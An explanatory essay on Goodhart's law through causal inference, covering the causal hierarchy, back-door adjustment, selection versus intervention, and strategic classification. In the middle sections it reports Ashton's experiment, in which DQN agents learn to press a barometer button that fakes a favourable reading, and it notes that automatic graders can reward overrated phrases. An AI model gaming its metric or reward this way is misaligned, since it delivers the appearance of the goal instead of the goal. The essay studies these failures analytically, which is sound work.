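These examples are instances of what Bareinboim and colleagues call the causal hierarchy theorem. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers. Associational questions are about the joint distribution when nobody intervenes. Interventional questions are about what would happen under do(M = m). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a student who failed would have passed with more homework.

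They say that a higher layer collapses to a lower one, for a given structural model, if every model that has the same observed variables and matches the given model on everything in the lower layer also matches it on everything in the higher layer. If the interventional layer collapsed to the associational layer, we could answer every question about interventions from a complete set of passive records.

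The theorem implies that almost no structural causal model has such a collapse. "Almost no" means that the models with a collapse form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models would have zero probability of being one of them. Such models do exist, however. In one of them, X is the toss of a fair coin and Y always equals X, and experiments on the two variables would settle every counterfactual question about them.

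For proxies, the important step is from observation to intervention, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove a stronger result about it. When a model has at least two observed variables, their joint distribution never determines the effects of every intervention. For any such model, the proof constructs a second one with the same joint distribution but different intervention effects. If the observed variables depend on one another at all, the second model has a single hidden cause that directly determines all of them. Such a model can reproduce any joint distribution, even though none of its observed variables affects another.

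If the variables are independent, the rival instead contains an effect that the records do not show. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment and four equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Takes the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated. The correlation is zero, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent, because all the patients the treatment would help are untreated.

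The theorem applies to models with finitely many variables, each taking finitely many values, and no causal loops. It doesn't cover the homework models, whose variables are continuous, but the calculation above establishes the result for them directly. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to coarse variables that summarise finer ones. Even if a coarse model matches all the observations of a detailed system, that almost never guarantees that it matches the effects of interventions on the system.

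The theorem implies that passive records always leave at least one question about interventions open, but not that they leave every such question open. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, is right that neither more data nor a larger model removes the limit. He also infers that systems which learn only from observational data, including virtually all current large language models, are provably restricted to associations. That does not follow if the training text includes reports of clinical trials, which contain information about interventions.

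### Records that do reveal direction

Statisticians can, however, sometimes work out which of two variables causes the other without an experiment. One method relies on noise that is not normally distributed. Suppose M is +1 or −1 depending on a coin toss, and G := M + e, where e is +1 or −1 depending on another toss. Subtracting M from G leaves e, which is independent of M. In the opposite direction, the best straight-line prediction of M from G is 0.5G. This prediction is exactly right when G is 2 or −2 and wrong by 1 when G is 0, so the error has zero correlation with G, but its size depends on G. Among models in which one variable causes the other and the effect is a multiple of the cause plus independent noise, only those in which M causes G fit these data.

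In 2006, Shimizu and colleagues used this asymmetry to build a method called LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model ("Gaussian" means normal). *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that the method has to test for full independence, not just correlation, because the errors from a least-squares line are uncorrelated with the predictor whichever variable is the predictor. If all the noise is non-normal, the method can also distinguish a chain such as M → U → G from a common cause. It fails in the homework example because a linear model with additive noise is reversible exactly when the cause and the noise are both normal, as Peters, Mooij and colleagues show in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013).

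The method therefore extracts more from the joint distribution than a correlation coefficient can, but it needs an assumption about how the data arise. A different kind of reverse model fits the coin-toss records perfectly. In this model, G is 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. M is +1 when G is 2 and −1 when G is −2, and a coin toss sets M when G is 0. The noise therefore affects M only when G is 0, and an analyst can exclude the model only by assuming that noise always adds to the effect of the cause. The analyst must also exclude a hidden coin that sets M and contributes to G, which would give the same records even though M has no effect on G.

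*GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) lists the assumptions of the two-variable method as non-normal noise, linearity, no loops and exogeneity, meaning here that no hidden factor connects the cause with the noise. The paper removes the need for a separate test for normal noise but keeps the causal assumptions. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) reports that the direction of causation can be recovered for nearly all models with additive noise, including nonlinear ones, and that the linear model with normal noise is one of the few exceptions.

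Even that exception disappears if the two noise terms have equal variances. The effect then always varies more than the cause, because it has as much noise as the cause plus some variation that comes from the cause. But whether two variances are equal depends on the units, so recording homework in minutes instead of hours could reverse the conclusion. The assumption is plausible only when there is some reason to think the quantities are on a common scale.

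Unlike the correlation, time order can rule out the reverse model. If students finished their homework before they learned the material, their knowledge cannot have caused the homework. The common-cause model remains possible, because interest can come before both. Dates can also mislead, since a test in July may measure knowledge that students already had in May, when they did the homework. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that fixing the order of the variables doesn't remove the gap one layer up either, between experiments and counterfactuals. They also show that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to close that gap in general.

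Measuring other variables can help more. Suppose some teachers set more past papers than others, and the school assigns students to teachers at random. Let Z be how many more papers than average a teacher sets, so that M := U + Z + e₁ in the past-papers model. Each unit of Z raises M by 1 and lowers G by 0.5. Dividing the change in G by the change in M gives −0.5, the correct effect, even though the school has never measured keenness. Z is called an instrument, and the division works only if Z affects knowledge through past papers alone. If the teachers who set more papers also explain the subject better, and this adds 0.8 to G for each unit of Z, the same calculation gives +0.3.

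Another approach looks for variables that are independent of each other and infers that no causal path connects them. This approach assumes faithfulness, which means that two causal effects never cancel exactly. In the past-papers model, changing the coefficient −0.5 to −1 would cause an exact cancellation, so M and G would have zero correlation even though each extra paper would lower knowledge by a full unit. Ibeling and Icard note that, for any fixed causal diagram, exact cancellations have measure zero. That makes faithfulness a fairly mild assumption in theory. But near-cancellations are more likely, and with a limited sample they look the same as exact ones.

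### Adjusting for a measured common cause

The most familiar way to estimate an effect from passive records is to measure the common cause and compare like with like:

P(G | do(M = m)) = Σᵤ P(G | M = m, U = u) P(U = u)

This is the back-door adjustment. It compares cases with the same value of U, then averages the results, weighting each value of U by its frequency in the whole population. Ordinary conditioning on M = m instead weights each value of U by its frequency among the cases with M = m. In the past-papers model, students who are equally keen know half a unit less for each extra paper, so the adjustment gives the correct effect of −0.5.

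It also works for Bareinboim and colleagues' drug. About 24 per cent of patients have hypertension, and all of them survive with the drug, while 70 per cent survive without it. Among patients without hypertension, about 2 per cent survive with the drug and 31 per cent without it. Weighting the two groups by their share of all patients gives the true survival rates of 25 per cent if everyone takes the drug and 40 per cent if nobody does. The official could have avoided the mistake by using records of a symptom.

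For the adjustment to work, U must account for every common cause of M and G and must not lie on the path from M to G. In the homework example, homework and knowledge are unrelated among students with equal interest, so adjusting for interest gives an effect of zero. This is correct in the common-cause model but wrong in the forward model, because homework there raises knowledge by creating interest, and comparing students with equal interest removes the whole effect. The records are the same in both cases, so the school can't tell from them whether it should have adjusted.

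A causal diagram supplies the missing information. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that an analyst who has a correct diagram and has measured every common cause can compute the effect of any intervention from passive records. If some common causes are hidden, the analyst can do this for some diagrams but not for others. For example, it is possible when a proxy affects the goal only through a measured intermediate step, provided that the hidden cause of proxy and goal doesn't affect that step directly. Bareinboim and colleagues cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", for the point that passive records are not enough in general without a causal diagram or some other causal assumption.

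If the causal diagram is wrong, the same records give wrong answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second model of the drug that matches the first on every combination of treatment, symptom and survival. In the second model the drug does nothing, and 44 per cent of patients would survive whether everyone took it or nobody did, but adjusting for hypertension would still give 25 and 40 per cent. The unrecorded factors that sometimes lead a physician to depart from the usual prescription affect survival only through the drug in the first model, but directly in the second.

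## Selecting high scores and raising scores

A school that admits students who already do a lot of homework gets students who know as much as its records predict, whichever of the homework models is true. The models disagree only about what happens when the school makes students do more homework. Garrabrant turned this difference into a test for causal failure. The test is to sample a world in which the proxy is already high, instead of causing it to be high, and look at the goal there. The failure was causal if it disappears in that world, and is one of the other kinds if it persists.

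### Hiring the best applicant and leaking the answers

Suppose an employer uses a written test to judge applicants' skill at a job. General ability is a common cause of the score M and the skill G. The equations are the same as in the common-cause model of homework, so the correlation between M and G is again 0.8.

The highest of 100 scores drawn from a normal curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An employer who hires the applicant with that score can expect their skill to be 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0, standard deviations above average. The expected skill is 0.5 standard deviations lower than the score because of regression to the mean.

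Now suppose someone leaks the answers, which adds 2.5 to a score. An average applicant then scores 2.5 as well, but their skill is still average. Anyone who expected skill to rise as much as the score is wrong by 2.5. Under Garrabrant's test, an applicant who scored 2.5 without help would still have skill 0.5 below their score, so 0.5 of the error is regressional and the other 2.0 is causal.

Selection and intervention can also occur together. Suppose a random 50 of the 100 applicants get the answers, and the employer, unaware of the leak, hires the top scorer. The person hired almost certainly had the answers, and scored about 4.75. The old relation predicts a skill of 3.8, but the expected skill is only 1.8, because the employer has in effect hired the best of 50 applicants. The leak therefore hardly affects the quality of the hire, but it makes the employer's prediction much too high.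 The small effect on quality depends on the leak adding the same amount to each of the 50 scores. If it gave all 50 people full marks, the employer would have to choose among them at random, and the expected skill would be zero.

### Outputs, training and policies

Selecting on the score changes how often each score occurs, but not the distribution of the goal at a given score, P(G | M = m). The leak does change that distribution, because a score of 2.5 now goes with lower average skill. This difference helps classify less obvious cases.

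Suppose someone generates ten drafts of a report, scores them with an automatic grader and keeps the best. The drafts existed before the grader scored them, so this is selection. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the chosen draft is on average 1.23 standard deviations better than a typical one. It may have scored well because of a phrase the grader overrates, but drafts with such phrases were already in the pool and are part of the reason the correlation was below 1. Choosing one of them is a regressional failure, or an extremal failure if such drafts dominate the highest scores.

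Training a system on the score is harder to classify. Each training step makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If training only reweighted the outputs that the system already produces, according to their scores alone, P(G | M = m) would stay the same and training would be a gradual form of selection. But each step changes parameters that the system uses for all its outputs, so it also affects outputs that nobody has scored. After many steps, the system may produce kinds of output that it almost never produced before. Two outputs with the same score may also become more common at different rates, because one may be easier to learn. A correlation measured on the original system's outputs therefore becomes less reliable as training goes on, and guarantees based on it must limit how far the system moves from its starting point.

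The last case is choosing among policies, which are rules for deciding what to do in each situation. Suppose the employer tries several training managers, each with a different policy, and keeps the one whose trainees score highest. This is selection, because the employer's choice doesn't change any of the policies. But each manager intervenes on the trainees, and one may raise scores by leaking the answers. If we apply Garrabrant's test to trainees, the failure is causal, because it disappears when we sample a trainee who scored highly without help. It remains if we apply the test to managers, since sampling one whose trainees score highly may well pick the one who leaks answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommender simulation was also a selection among policies, because the scores for each setting already included its effects on the user's taste.

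### Correlations across people and across actions

This ambiguity leads to an objection to the whole distinction, which is that every optimiser only selects. On this view, a manager who leaks the answers has picked that action from the possible actions, just as the employer picked an applicant from the applicants. If intervening is just selecting an action, the statistics of selection should apply to it too.

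The premise is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the correlation describes the things being selected. The figure of 0.8 describes how score and skill vary from one applicant to another. It contains almost no information about how they vary from one action to another. To find that out, the employer would have to try each action on a large random group of applicants and measure both outcomes. The results might look like these invented ones, in standard deviations:

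| Action | Average change in score | Average change in skill |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Run a training course | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coach applicants in test technique | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Leak the answers | 2.5 | 0 |

Across these four actions, the correlation between the change in score and the change in skill is −0.19, even though the correlation between score and skill across applicants is 0.8. If the employer picks the action that raises scores most, it will leak the answers, which does not improve skill. But this time the employer could have foreseen the problem from the correlation across actions, which includes the actions' effects because the employer assigned them at random. Medical researchers use the same idea when they compare a treatment's effect on a marker with its effect on survival across many trials.

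Even when actions are assigned at random, the employer has to compare the group averages to learn what the actions do. If the employer instead pools all the applicants from the four equal groups and correlates their individual scores with their skills, the correlation is 0.52, but most of that comes from differences in ability within each group.

It also matters who chose the actions in the records. If an analyst conditions on every direct cause of an action, the observed distribution of outcomes after the action is the same as the distribution under an intervention. In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue that a reinforcement learning agent learning from its own experience meets this condition, because it has access to whatever it based its decisions on. Someone learning from another agent's records may lack that access. In one of their examples,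 a hockey player sometimes plays injured, and the injury affects both whether the player shoots and whether the shot scores. The player can take the injury into account, but a coach who doesn't know about it will misjudge the effect of shooting.

On this view, a system that learns by acting should be fairly safe from causal failure.

### The dog and the barometer

Ashton's *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this with a small simulation. A dog must decide when to go for a walk and whether to wear its coat. It can see the current weather and a barometer, but the weather on the walk depends on the air pressure, which it can't see. In the first experiment, the pressure in each period is high or low with equal probability, regardless of the pressure in the previous period. The barometer shows the pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time. High pressure brings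 sun in the next period 90 per cent of the time, and low pressure brings rain just as often.

The dog gets the following rewards when it leaves:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| With a coat | 4 | −8 |
| Without a coat | −8 | 8 |

Instead of leaving, the dog can wait for one period or press a button on the barometer, each with a penalty of 1. Pressing the button makes the next reading high whatever the pressure is. This is metric manipulation, since it has no effect on the weather.

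If the barometer reads high and the dog hasn't pressed the button, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, and leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. If the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sun is 50 per cent and leaving without a coat earns nothing on average. The best strategy is to wait until the barometer reads high and then leave without a coat, which earns 4.12 on average after the penalty for waiting. A dog that presses the button whenever the reading is low earns 2.06. It would do better to leave at once and wear its coat only when the reading is low, which earns 3.48.

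Ashton trained two standard algorithms on this problem. DQN (deep Q-network) uses a neural network to estimate the total future reward, or Q-value, of each action in each situation. It trains on random samples of its stored past experience (experience replay). It is off-policy, so it can learn about the best policy while following a different one. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is on-policy, so it learns only about the policy it is currently following, which it gradually adjusts. Ashton used the default settings, with 100,000 training episodes for DQN and 20,000 for A2C, which needed fewer. He trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure visible and ten times with it hidden, then tested the learned strategies over 10,000 episodes.

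| Algorithm | Pressure | Strategies learned in ten runs | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Visible | 10 wait for high pressure | 5.39 |
| A2C | Visible | 7 wait, 3 leave at once and dress for the forecast | 4.80 |
| DQN | Hidden | 10 press the button when the reading is low | 2.05 |
| A2C | Hidden | 10 wait for a high reading | 4.15 |

When the pressure was hidden, every DQN run learned to press the button and no A2C run did. DQN wasn't simply the weaker algorithm, since it did better than A2C when the pressure was visible.

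In a second experiment, the pressure stayed the same from one period to the next 75 per cent of the time. This made waiting less useful, but the current weather now gave some information about the pressure. With the pressure hidden, all ten A2C runs found the best strategy, which combined the barometer reading with the weather, and their mean reward was 3.58. Eight DQN runs again pressed the button whenever the reading was low. The other two pressed it unless the barometer and the weather both indicated high pressure. DQN's mean reward was 0.87.

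### What the dog's memory leaves out

Ashton suggests that DQN failed because its memory doesn't record the previous action. DQN therefore mixes the good results of leaving after a real high reading with the poor results of leaving after a press, and it learns a single value for a high reading that averages the two.

The rewards in the first experiment show how this could work. A dog that chooses among its four actions at random gets 40 per cent of its high readings after a press. Leaving without a coat at a high reading therefore earns 0.6 × 5.12, or 3.07, on average. Ashton's setup discounts rewards by 5 per cent per period of delay. The table compares the values that a low reading then seems to offer with the true values.

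| Action at a low reading | Value from the mixed records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then leave without a coat | 1.92 | −1.00 |
| Leave now with a coat | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Wait for another reading | 1.37 | 2.73 |

The mixed records reverse the order of the three actions. Pressing looks better than waiting because both carry the same penalty, but pressing always produces a high reading and waiting does so only half the time. However, pressing looks better than leaving with a coat only if presses account for less than about 42 per cent of the high readings in memory. A dog that pressed at every low reading would raise that share to 50 per cent. An algorithm that kept only recent experience should therefore stop pressing at some point and start wearing the coat, whereas one that also kept its early random experience might go on pressing. This supports Ashton's suspicion that experience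 replay explains the pressing, although he offers this only as a hypothesis and didn't test it by removing the memory.

In the first experiment, the error would disappear if the dog's observations included its last action, because it could then learn separate values for a high reading after a press and a high reading without one. Ashton concedes that adding past observations and actions may solve the problem, but argues that real applications almost certainly have hidden variables and that an action's effects may last longer than the history the designer included. That is a good reason to expect similar errors elsewhere, but his experiment doesn't show how common they are.

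The result is compatible with Schulte and Poupart's claim that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning, which for them includes learning from a store of one's own experience. The records give the correct average effect of leaving without a coat at a high reading, for the mixture of readings in the memory. DQN's mistake is to use that average as the value of making the reading high. In Schulte and Poupart's analysis of hidden states, the agent has a belief about what it can't observe, and that belief could distinguish the two kinds of high reading. DQN in Ashton's experiment had only the current observation.

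### On-policy learning or looking further ahead

Ashton was surprised that A2C succeeded with the same limited observations, and suggested that its on-policy learning might be the reason. But DQN and A2C also differ in other ways, such as how far they look ahead. DQN normally adds one step's reward to its estimate for the next situation. A2C usually adds up the actual rewards over several steps, which in such short episodes often means all of them. The actual rewards after a press are poor, even though a high reading looks good on average.

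Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) analyse this difference in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. One-step learning treats each observation as if it were the complete state, so it combines all the histories that lead to the same observation. Averaging the actual total rewards doesn't rely on that assumption. They prove that the two methods give the same values when the agent can observe the full state, and almost always give different ones in a broad class of problems where it can't. A difference between the values can therefore warn that the agent isn't observing the full state. For the dog that presses and then leaves without a coat, the figures in the table would be 1.92 and −1.

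An experiment in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) supports this. An agent starts in a red or a green state and can move to one of two blue states, which look identical to it. One action earns 3 in the first blue state but loses points in the second, while the other action earns 1 in both. In every run, a one-step Q-learner averaged over the two blue states, chose the safe action and earned 1.0. An evolutionary algorithm scored whole policies by the rewards they earned and kept the better ones. About 80 per cent of its population converged on a policy that avoids the second blue state and earns 1.875 on average. Neither method could tell the blue states apart, but the evolutionary algorithm didn't need to because it selected whole policies by their results.

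On-policy learning doesn't always prevent the error. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studies an actor-critic learner that controls one variable while another, which it can't observe, keeps disturbing it. The best policy available to the learner has a cost only 10.4 per cent higher than an ideal controller's. But the policy at which learning is expected to stop has a cost 35 per cent higher than that of the best available policy. In its one-step value estimates, the learner attributes the hidden variable's influence to the visible one, so it greatly overestimates the cost of large values of the visible variable. In each of six simulated runs that began at the best available policy, the learner moved away from it.

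Looking further ahead before relying on the value estimates removed the problem in Gözel's model. Adding memory of past observations made no difference in the accompanying experiments, though Gözel doesn't claim that memory is useless in general. The results suggest that A2C's longer lookahead may have mattered more than its on-policy learning. Varying the two separately on the dog's problem could test this.

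### Tests on larger problems

Later work has looked for similar errors in Atari video games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) begins with a two-step example. An agent chooses its first action at random and then repeats it, which always earns a reward of 1. In records that omit the first action, both second actions always earn the reward, so a learner using those records wrongly estimates that the choice of second action makes no difference.

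Their larger test compared two ways of collecting experience for a learner that could see only a short stretch of each game. In one, the agent playing the game was limited to equally short stretches, while in the other it could use the whole history. The choice of method changed the learner's average score across games by about 10 per cent. They had shortened the stretches to strengthen the effect, and they note that limiting the agent to what the learner can see doesn't remove every hidden common cause.

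*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) hides parts of the Atari screen from a learner that has records from a demonstrator. A version of DQN that allows for hidden common causes matched or beat the demonstrator within a million steps. An ordinary DQN that learned from its own play of the masked games scored almost nothing in that time but usually began to improve after about three million steps, so the hidden information slowed its learning without making the task impossible.

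There is also evidence that the problem is less common than these designs might suggest. *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) added the player's previous action to the screen in recordings of 20 Atari games. Players often repeat actions, so a learner might mistake this display for a reason to act, but that happened in only a few of the games. Where the confusion occurs, the paper's results suggest that more of the same skewed data is unlikely to fix it.

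## Where the intervention lands

Ashton's dog could change the barometer's reading only by tampering with the barometer. A school that wants higher marks can act on any variable that affects them. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal failure, depending on whether the regulator acts on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on an intermediary between them, or on the metric itself. In each example below, marks and knowledge start with an average of 0 and a correlation of 0.8.

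### Three places to act

A student's study skills, X, might improve both the mark M and the knowledge G:

M := X + e₁

G := X + e₂

X has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.25. If the school trains every student until X = 2, marks and knowledge both rise by 2 on average. But students now differ only in their noise terms, which are independent, so the correlation falls to zero.

In the intermediary case, knowledge affects what the student writes in the exam, which is now X, and the examiner turns that into a mark:

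X := G + e₁

M := X + e₂

G has variance 1, and the noise terms have variances 0.3125 and 0.25. Suppose every student memorises the same model answers, which sets X to 2. The average mark rises to 2, but nobody knows any more mathematics, and the remaining differences between marks are the examiner's errors. An AI developer gets a similar result if the answers to a test end up in a system's training data.

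If the metric instead affects the goal through the intermediary, intervening on the intermediary improves the goal without changing the metric. For example, a school might record attendance, which improves learning because attending gets students to practise. If the school gets everyone to practise at home, knowledge improves while the attendance figures stay the same.

In metric manipulation, the teacher writes M := 2 in the register. If the teacher alters only a random half of the marks, the rest still carry information. The table compares the actions.

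| Action | Average mark | Average knowledge | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Set the shared cause to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Set the intermediary to 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set every mark to 2 | 2 | 0 | None, because marks don't vary |
| Set a random half of the marks to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 |

The correlation can also disappear without an intervention. If an employer interviews only people whose study skills are at X = 2, marks and knowledge are uncorrelated among those people too. Manheim and Garrabrant don't count this as a causal failure, because the employer has only selected people. They say it resembles an extremal failure.

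### Correlation and benefit

Manheim and Garrabrant say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse. By that definition, training everyone's study skills produces a Goodhart effect even though it raises knowledge by 2. They acknowledge that the outcome needn't be worse than before, but they are concerned that further selection or intervention based on the metric can be counterproductive. A college that admitted the trained students with the highest marks would select for luck, and its students would know no more than those it rejected.

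Their own example involves two tests whose scores are correlated. A teacher trains general test-taking skills, and they expect the correlation between the tests to fall. This happens only if the training makes students more alike. In the model with study skills, four kinds of training could produce the same average benefit:

| Training | New value of X | Average mark and knowledge | Correlation |
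|---|---|---|---|
| The same gain for everyone | X + 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Larger gains for weaker students | 2 + 0.5X | 2 | 0.50 |
| The same final level for everyone | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Larger gains for stronger students | 2 + 2X | 2 | 0.94 |

The benefit depends on the average of X and the correlation depends on its variance, so a policy can change either one without changing the other.

The correlation can also stay perfect while the goal gets worse. Suppose that marks measure knowledge exactly, so M = G. The school then drills every student in exam technique. The drill takes time from teaching, which lowers each student's knowledge by 1, but it adds 2 to the mark that their remaining knowledge would earn. Every mark therefore rises by 1, even though every student knows less. Because the drill affects everyone equally, the correlation between marks and knowledge is still exactly 1.

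A school board that monitored the correlation between marks and knowledge would therefore worry about extra help for weaker students and see nothing wrong with the drill. A college can use the correlation to judge how well it can choose among the students after the policy. To learn whether the policy helped, the board has to compare the average knowledge of students who received it with that of similar students who did not.

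### Two definitions of causal failure

Garrabrant's first definition, which MIRI repeated when it announced the later paper, applies when the correlation between proxy and goal is non-causal. In the later paper, the essential point is that the regulator's own action changes the relation between the two. Both definitions cover the altered marks, but only the later one covers Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example.

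A developer uses a model of wind speeds to plan a wind farm. Wind drives windmills, so the correlation between wind speed and power is causal. But many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the earlier relation. In an invented example, the wind blows at 10 metres per second before anyone builds, and each windmill slows it by 0.1 metres per second across the whole farm. The power from each windmill is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, so n windmills produce n(10 − 0.1n)³ units. A developer who ignores the slowing expects 50,000 units from 50 windmills and gets 6,250. Building 25 would have produced about 10,550.

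Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of failure requires neither uncertainty nor misunderstanding, because the action itself causes it. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* argues instead that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding causal relationships. It counts a result as a failure only if the decision-maker, on learning of it, can see that a different intervention would have been better. A developer who knew the formula would build 25 windmills and get the expected power, so the result would not count as a failure, even though the wind had slowed to 7.5 metres per second.

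*Goodhart Typology* calls the ignorant developer's mistake a non-interference failure. The developer's causal model would have been accurate if the developer had not acted, but it left out some effects of acting. According to the essay, intervening on a causal diagram's variables does not, strictly speaking, change the diagram. If the diagram seems to change, it was missing something, in this case an arrow from the number of windmills to the wind speed.

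The disagreement is mostly about whether "failure" describes the relation or the decision. Manheim and Garrabrant later attribute causal failures to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight, which is close to the other essay's position. But the windmill example shows that Garrabrant's first definition was too narrow, because a developer can start with an entirely causal correlation and still be badly wrong about the effect of acting on it.

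### The position of the proxy

The effect of raising a proxy also depends on its position relative to the goal in the causal graph. *Goodhart Typology* extends a framework with four positions: child, sibling, parent and disconnected.

A child proxy is an effect of the goal, like homework in the reverse model, and a sibling proxy shares a cause with the goal, like homework in the common-cause model. Raising either one directly therefore does not change the goal. *Goodhart Typology* suggests that the protein plaques that accompany Alzheimer's disease may be an effect of the disease rather than a cause. If so, a drug that removes them won't necessarily help patients.

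A disconnected proxy has no causal link with the goal. *Goodhart Typology* mentions the "blue zones", regions whose inhabitants supposedly live unusually long because of their diet, exercise and social life. More recent evidence suggests that poor record keeping, which allowed fraud, explains the exceptional number of very old people reported there. To the extent that this is right, the local way of life was correlated with recorded ages rather than real ones, so the correlation is no reason to copy that way of life.

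A proxy can fail even when it is a parent of the goal, seemingly the safest kind because it causes the goal. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the old story of Soviet factories that officials judged by the number of nails they made. More nails are worth more if their size and strength stay the same. An extra machine increases the number without changing size or strength, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould also increases the number, but it makes each nail smaller, so a factory that chooses its moulds by the count ends up making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails.

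The essay concludes that a proxy works well if it is a bottleneck, meaning that every causal path from the factory's decisions to the value of its output passes through the proxy. The number of nails is not a bottleneck, because the choice of mould also affects value through the size of the nails. Even a bottleneck works only while the goal keeps rising with it, which the essay assumes.

Two commenters on the essay reduce the problem to a formula. Let x be the quantity of nails, y their quality and x + y their value, and suppose the factory can reach any combination with x² + y² ≤ 2. A factory at x = 0.5 and y = 0.5 can raise its quantity to 1.32 without lowering quality, which raises the value from 1 to 1.82. The best combination is x = 1 and y = 1, with a value of 2. From there, the factory can make more nails only by making them worse, and at x = 1.4 the quality is 0.2 and the value is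 1.6.

*Constructing Goodhart* argues that most organisations have already made the improvements that have no drawbacks, since nobody objects to them. Any further gain in one measure must then worsen another. The goal may still improve at first. A perfectionist factory at x = 0.5 and y = 1.32 would benefit from making more nails until it reached x = 1. Making more nails beyond that point harms the goal, and the nail count doesn't show where that point is.

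Majka and colleagues propose another division of the causal structures in which learning from a proxy can go wrong. In the first, familiar structure, a confounding factor makes the proxy a sibling of the goal. They introduce a second, called "mirror confounding", and adapt a third, a cascading structure, from earlier work. Each has a goal, a proxy and the variables the model learns from, and some also have hidden variables. In the abstract, they report that proxy and goal become misaligned when a system learns on such a structure without taking it into account, but they don't define mirror confounding or the cascading structure there.

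### When someone else acts

The other agent in an adversarial failure can do harm without intervening on anything. In a model by Manheim and Garrabrant, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent has its own goal, G_A, and favours options with a high G_A × X.

For example, an employer tests applicants from a recruitment agency. G_R is an applicant's skill, X is how far the test overrates them and G_A is the agency's commission. Suppose all three are independent standard normal variables. If the agency sent everyone, an applicant who scored 3 would have an expected skill of 1.5, and the agency's expected commission would be average. Suppose instead that the agency sends only the 10% of applicants with the highest G_A × X. (The product is also high when G_A and X are both far below average, but such applicants rarely score well.)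 An applicant who scores 3 now has an expected skill of only about 1.2, and the agency's expected commission is about 1.2 standard deviations above average.

The agency has changed only the pool from which the employer selects, not anyone's skill, score or commission, so this is a failure of selection that an adversary has made worse. The agency could also intervene, for instance by coaching its best-paying applicants for the test. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversarial failures can follow any of the other three patterns.

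A reward can also create an adversary. In colonial India, according to a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly untrue, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras and killed them to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before. The metric in this story is the sum of two causes:

Dead cobras := wild cobras killed + farmed cobras killed

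Before the reward, nobody farmed cobras, so the number of dead cobras equalled the number of wild cobras people had killed. The reward gave people a reason to farm them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the normal cobra effect as a case where the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant in the system the regulator studied. If the cause was constant, even complete records from before the reward would not show the effect of changing it.

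### Gaming and improvement

People who respond to a metric may also do what the regulator hoped. A reward for killing cobras could have led people to hunt wild ones. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early mathematical treatment of such responses, models them as a two-player game. One player publishes a classifier, a rule that sorts people by their recorded features, and the other then adjusts those features. The paper describes gaming as using methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules to gain an unintended advantage, so whether a response counts as gaming depends on what the rule's designer intended.

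Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between improvement and gaming causally. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn this contribute more. The rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions leave the applicants' skill unchanged.

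Their model has two parts. The first describes what people do. Someone with features x chooses the change a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the classifier's decision and c is the cost of the change. The second part is a structural causal model, which gives the person's true quality Y after the change. The improvement that the rule produces is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

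where E stands for the average over everyone. If I(f) is positive, Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement, and otherwise that it incentivises gaming. Because I(f) is an average, a rule that leads one applicant in ten to study and the other nine to cheat counts as incentivising improvement, provided that cheating doesn't lower skill. A rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming. The definition is better suited to judging a rule as a whole than to judging a person's conduct.

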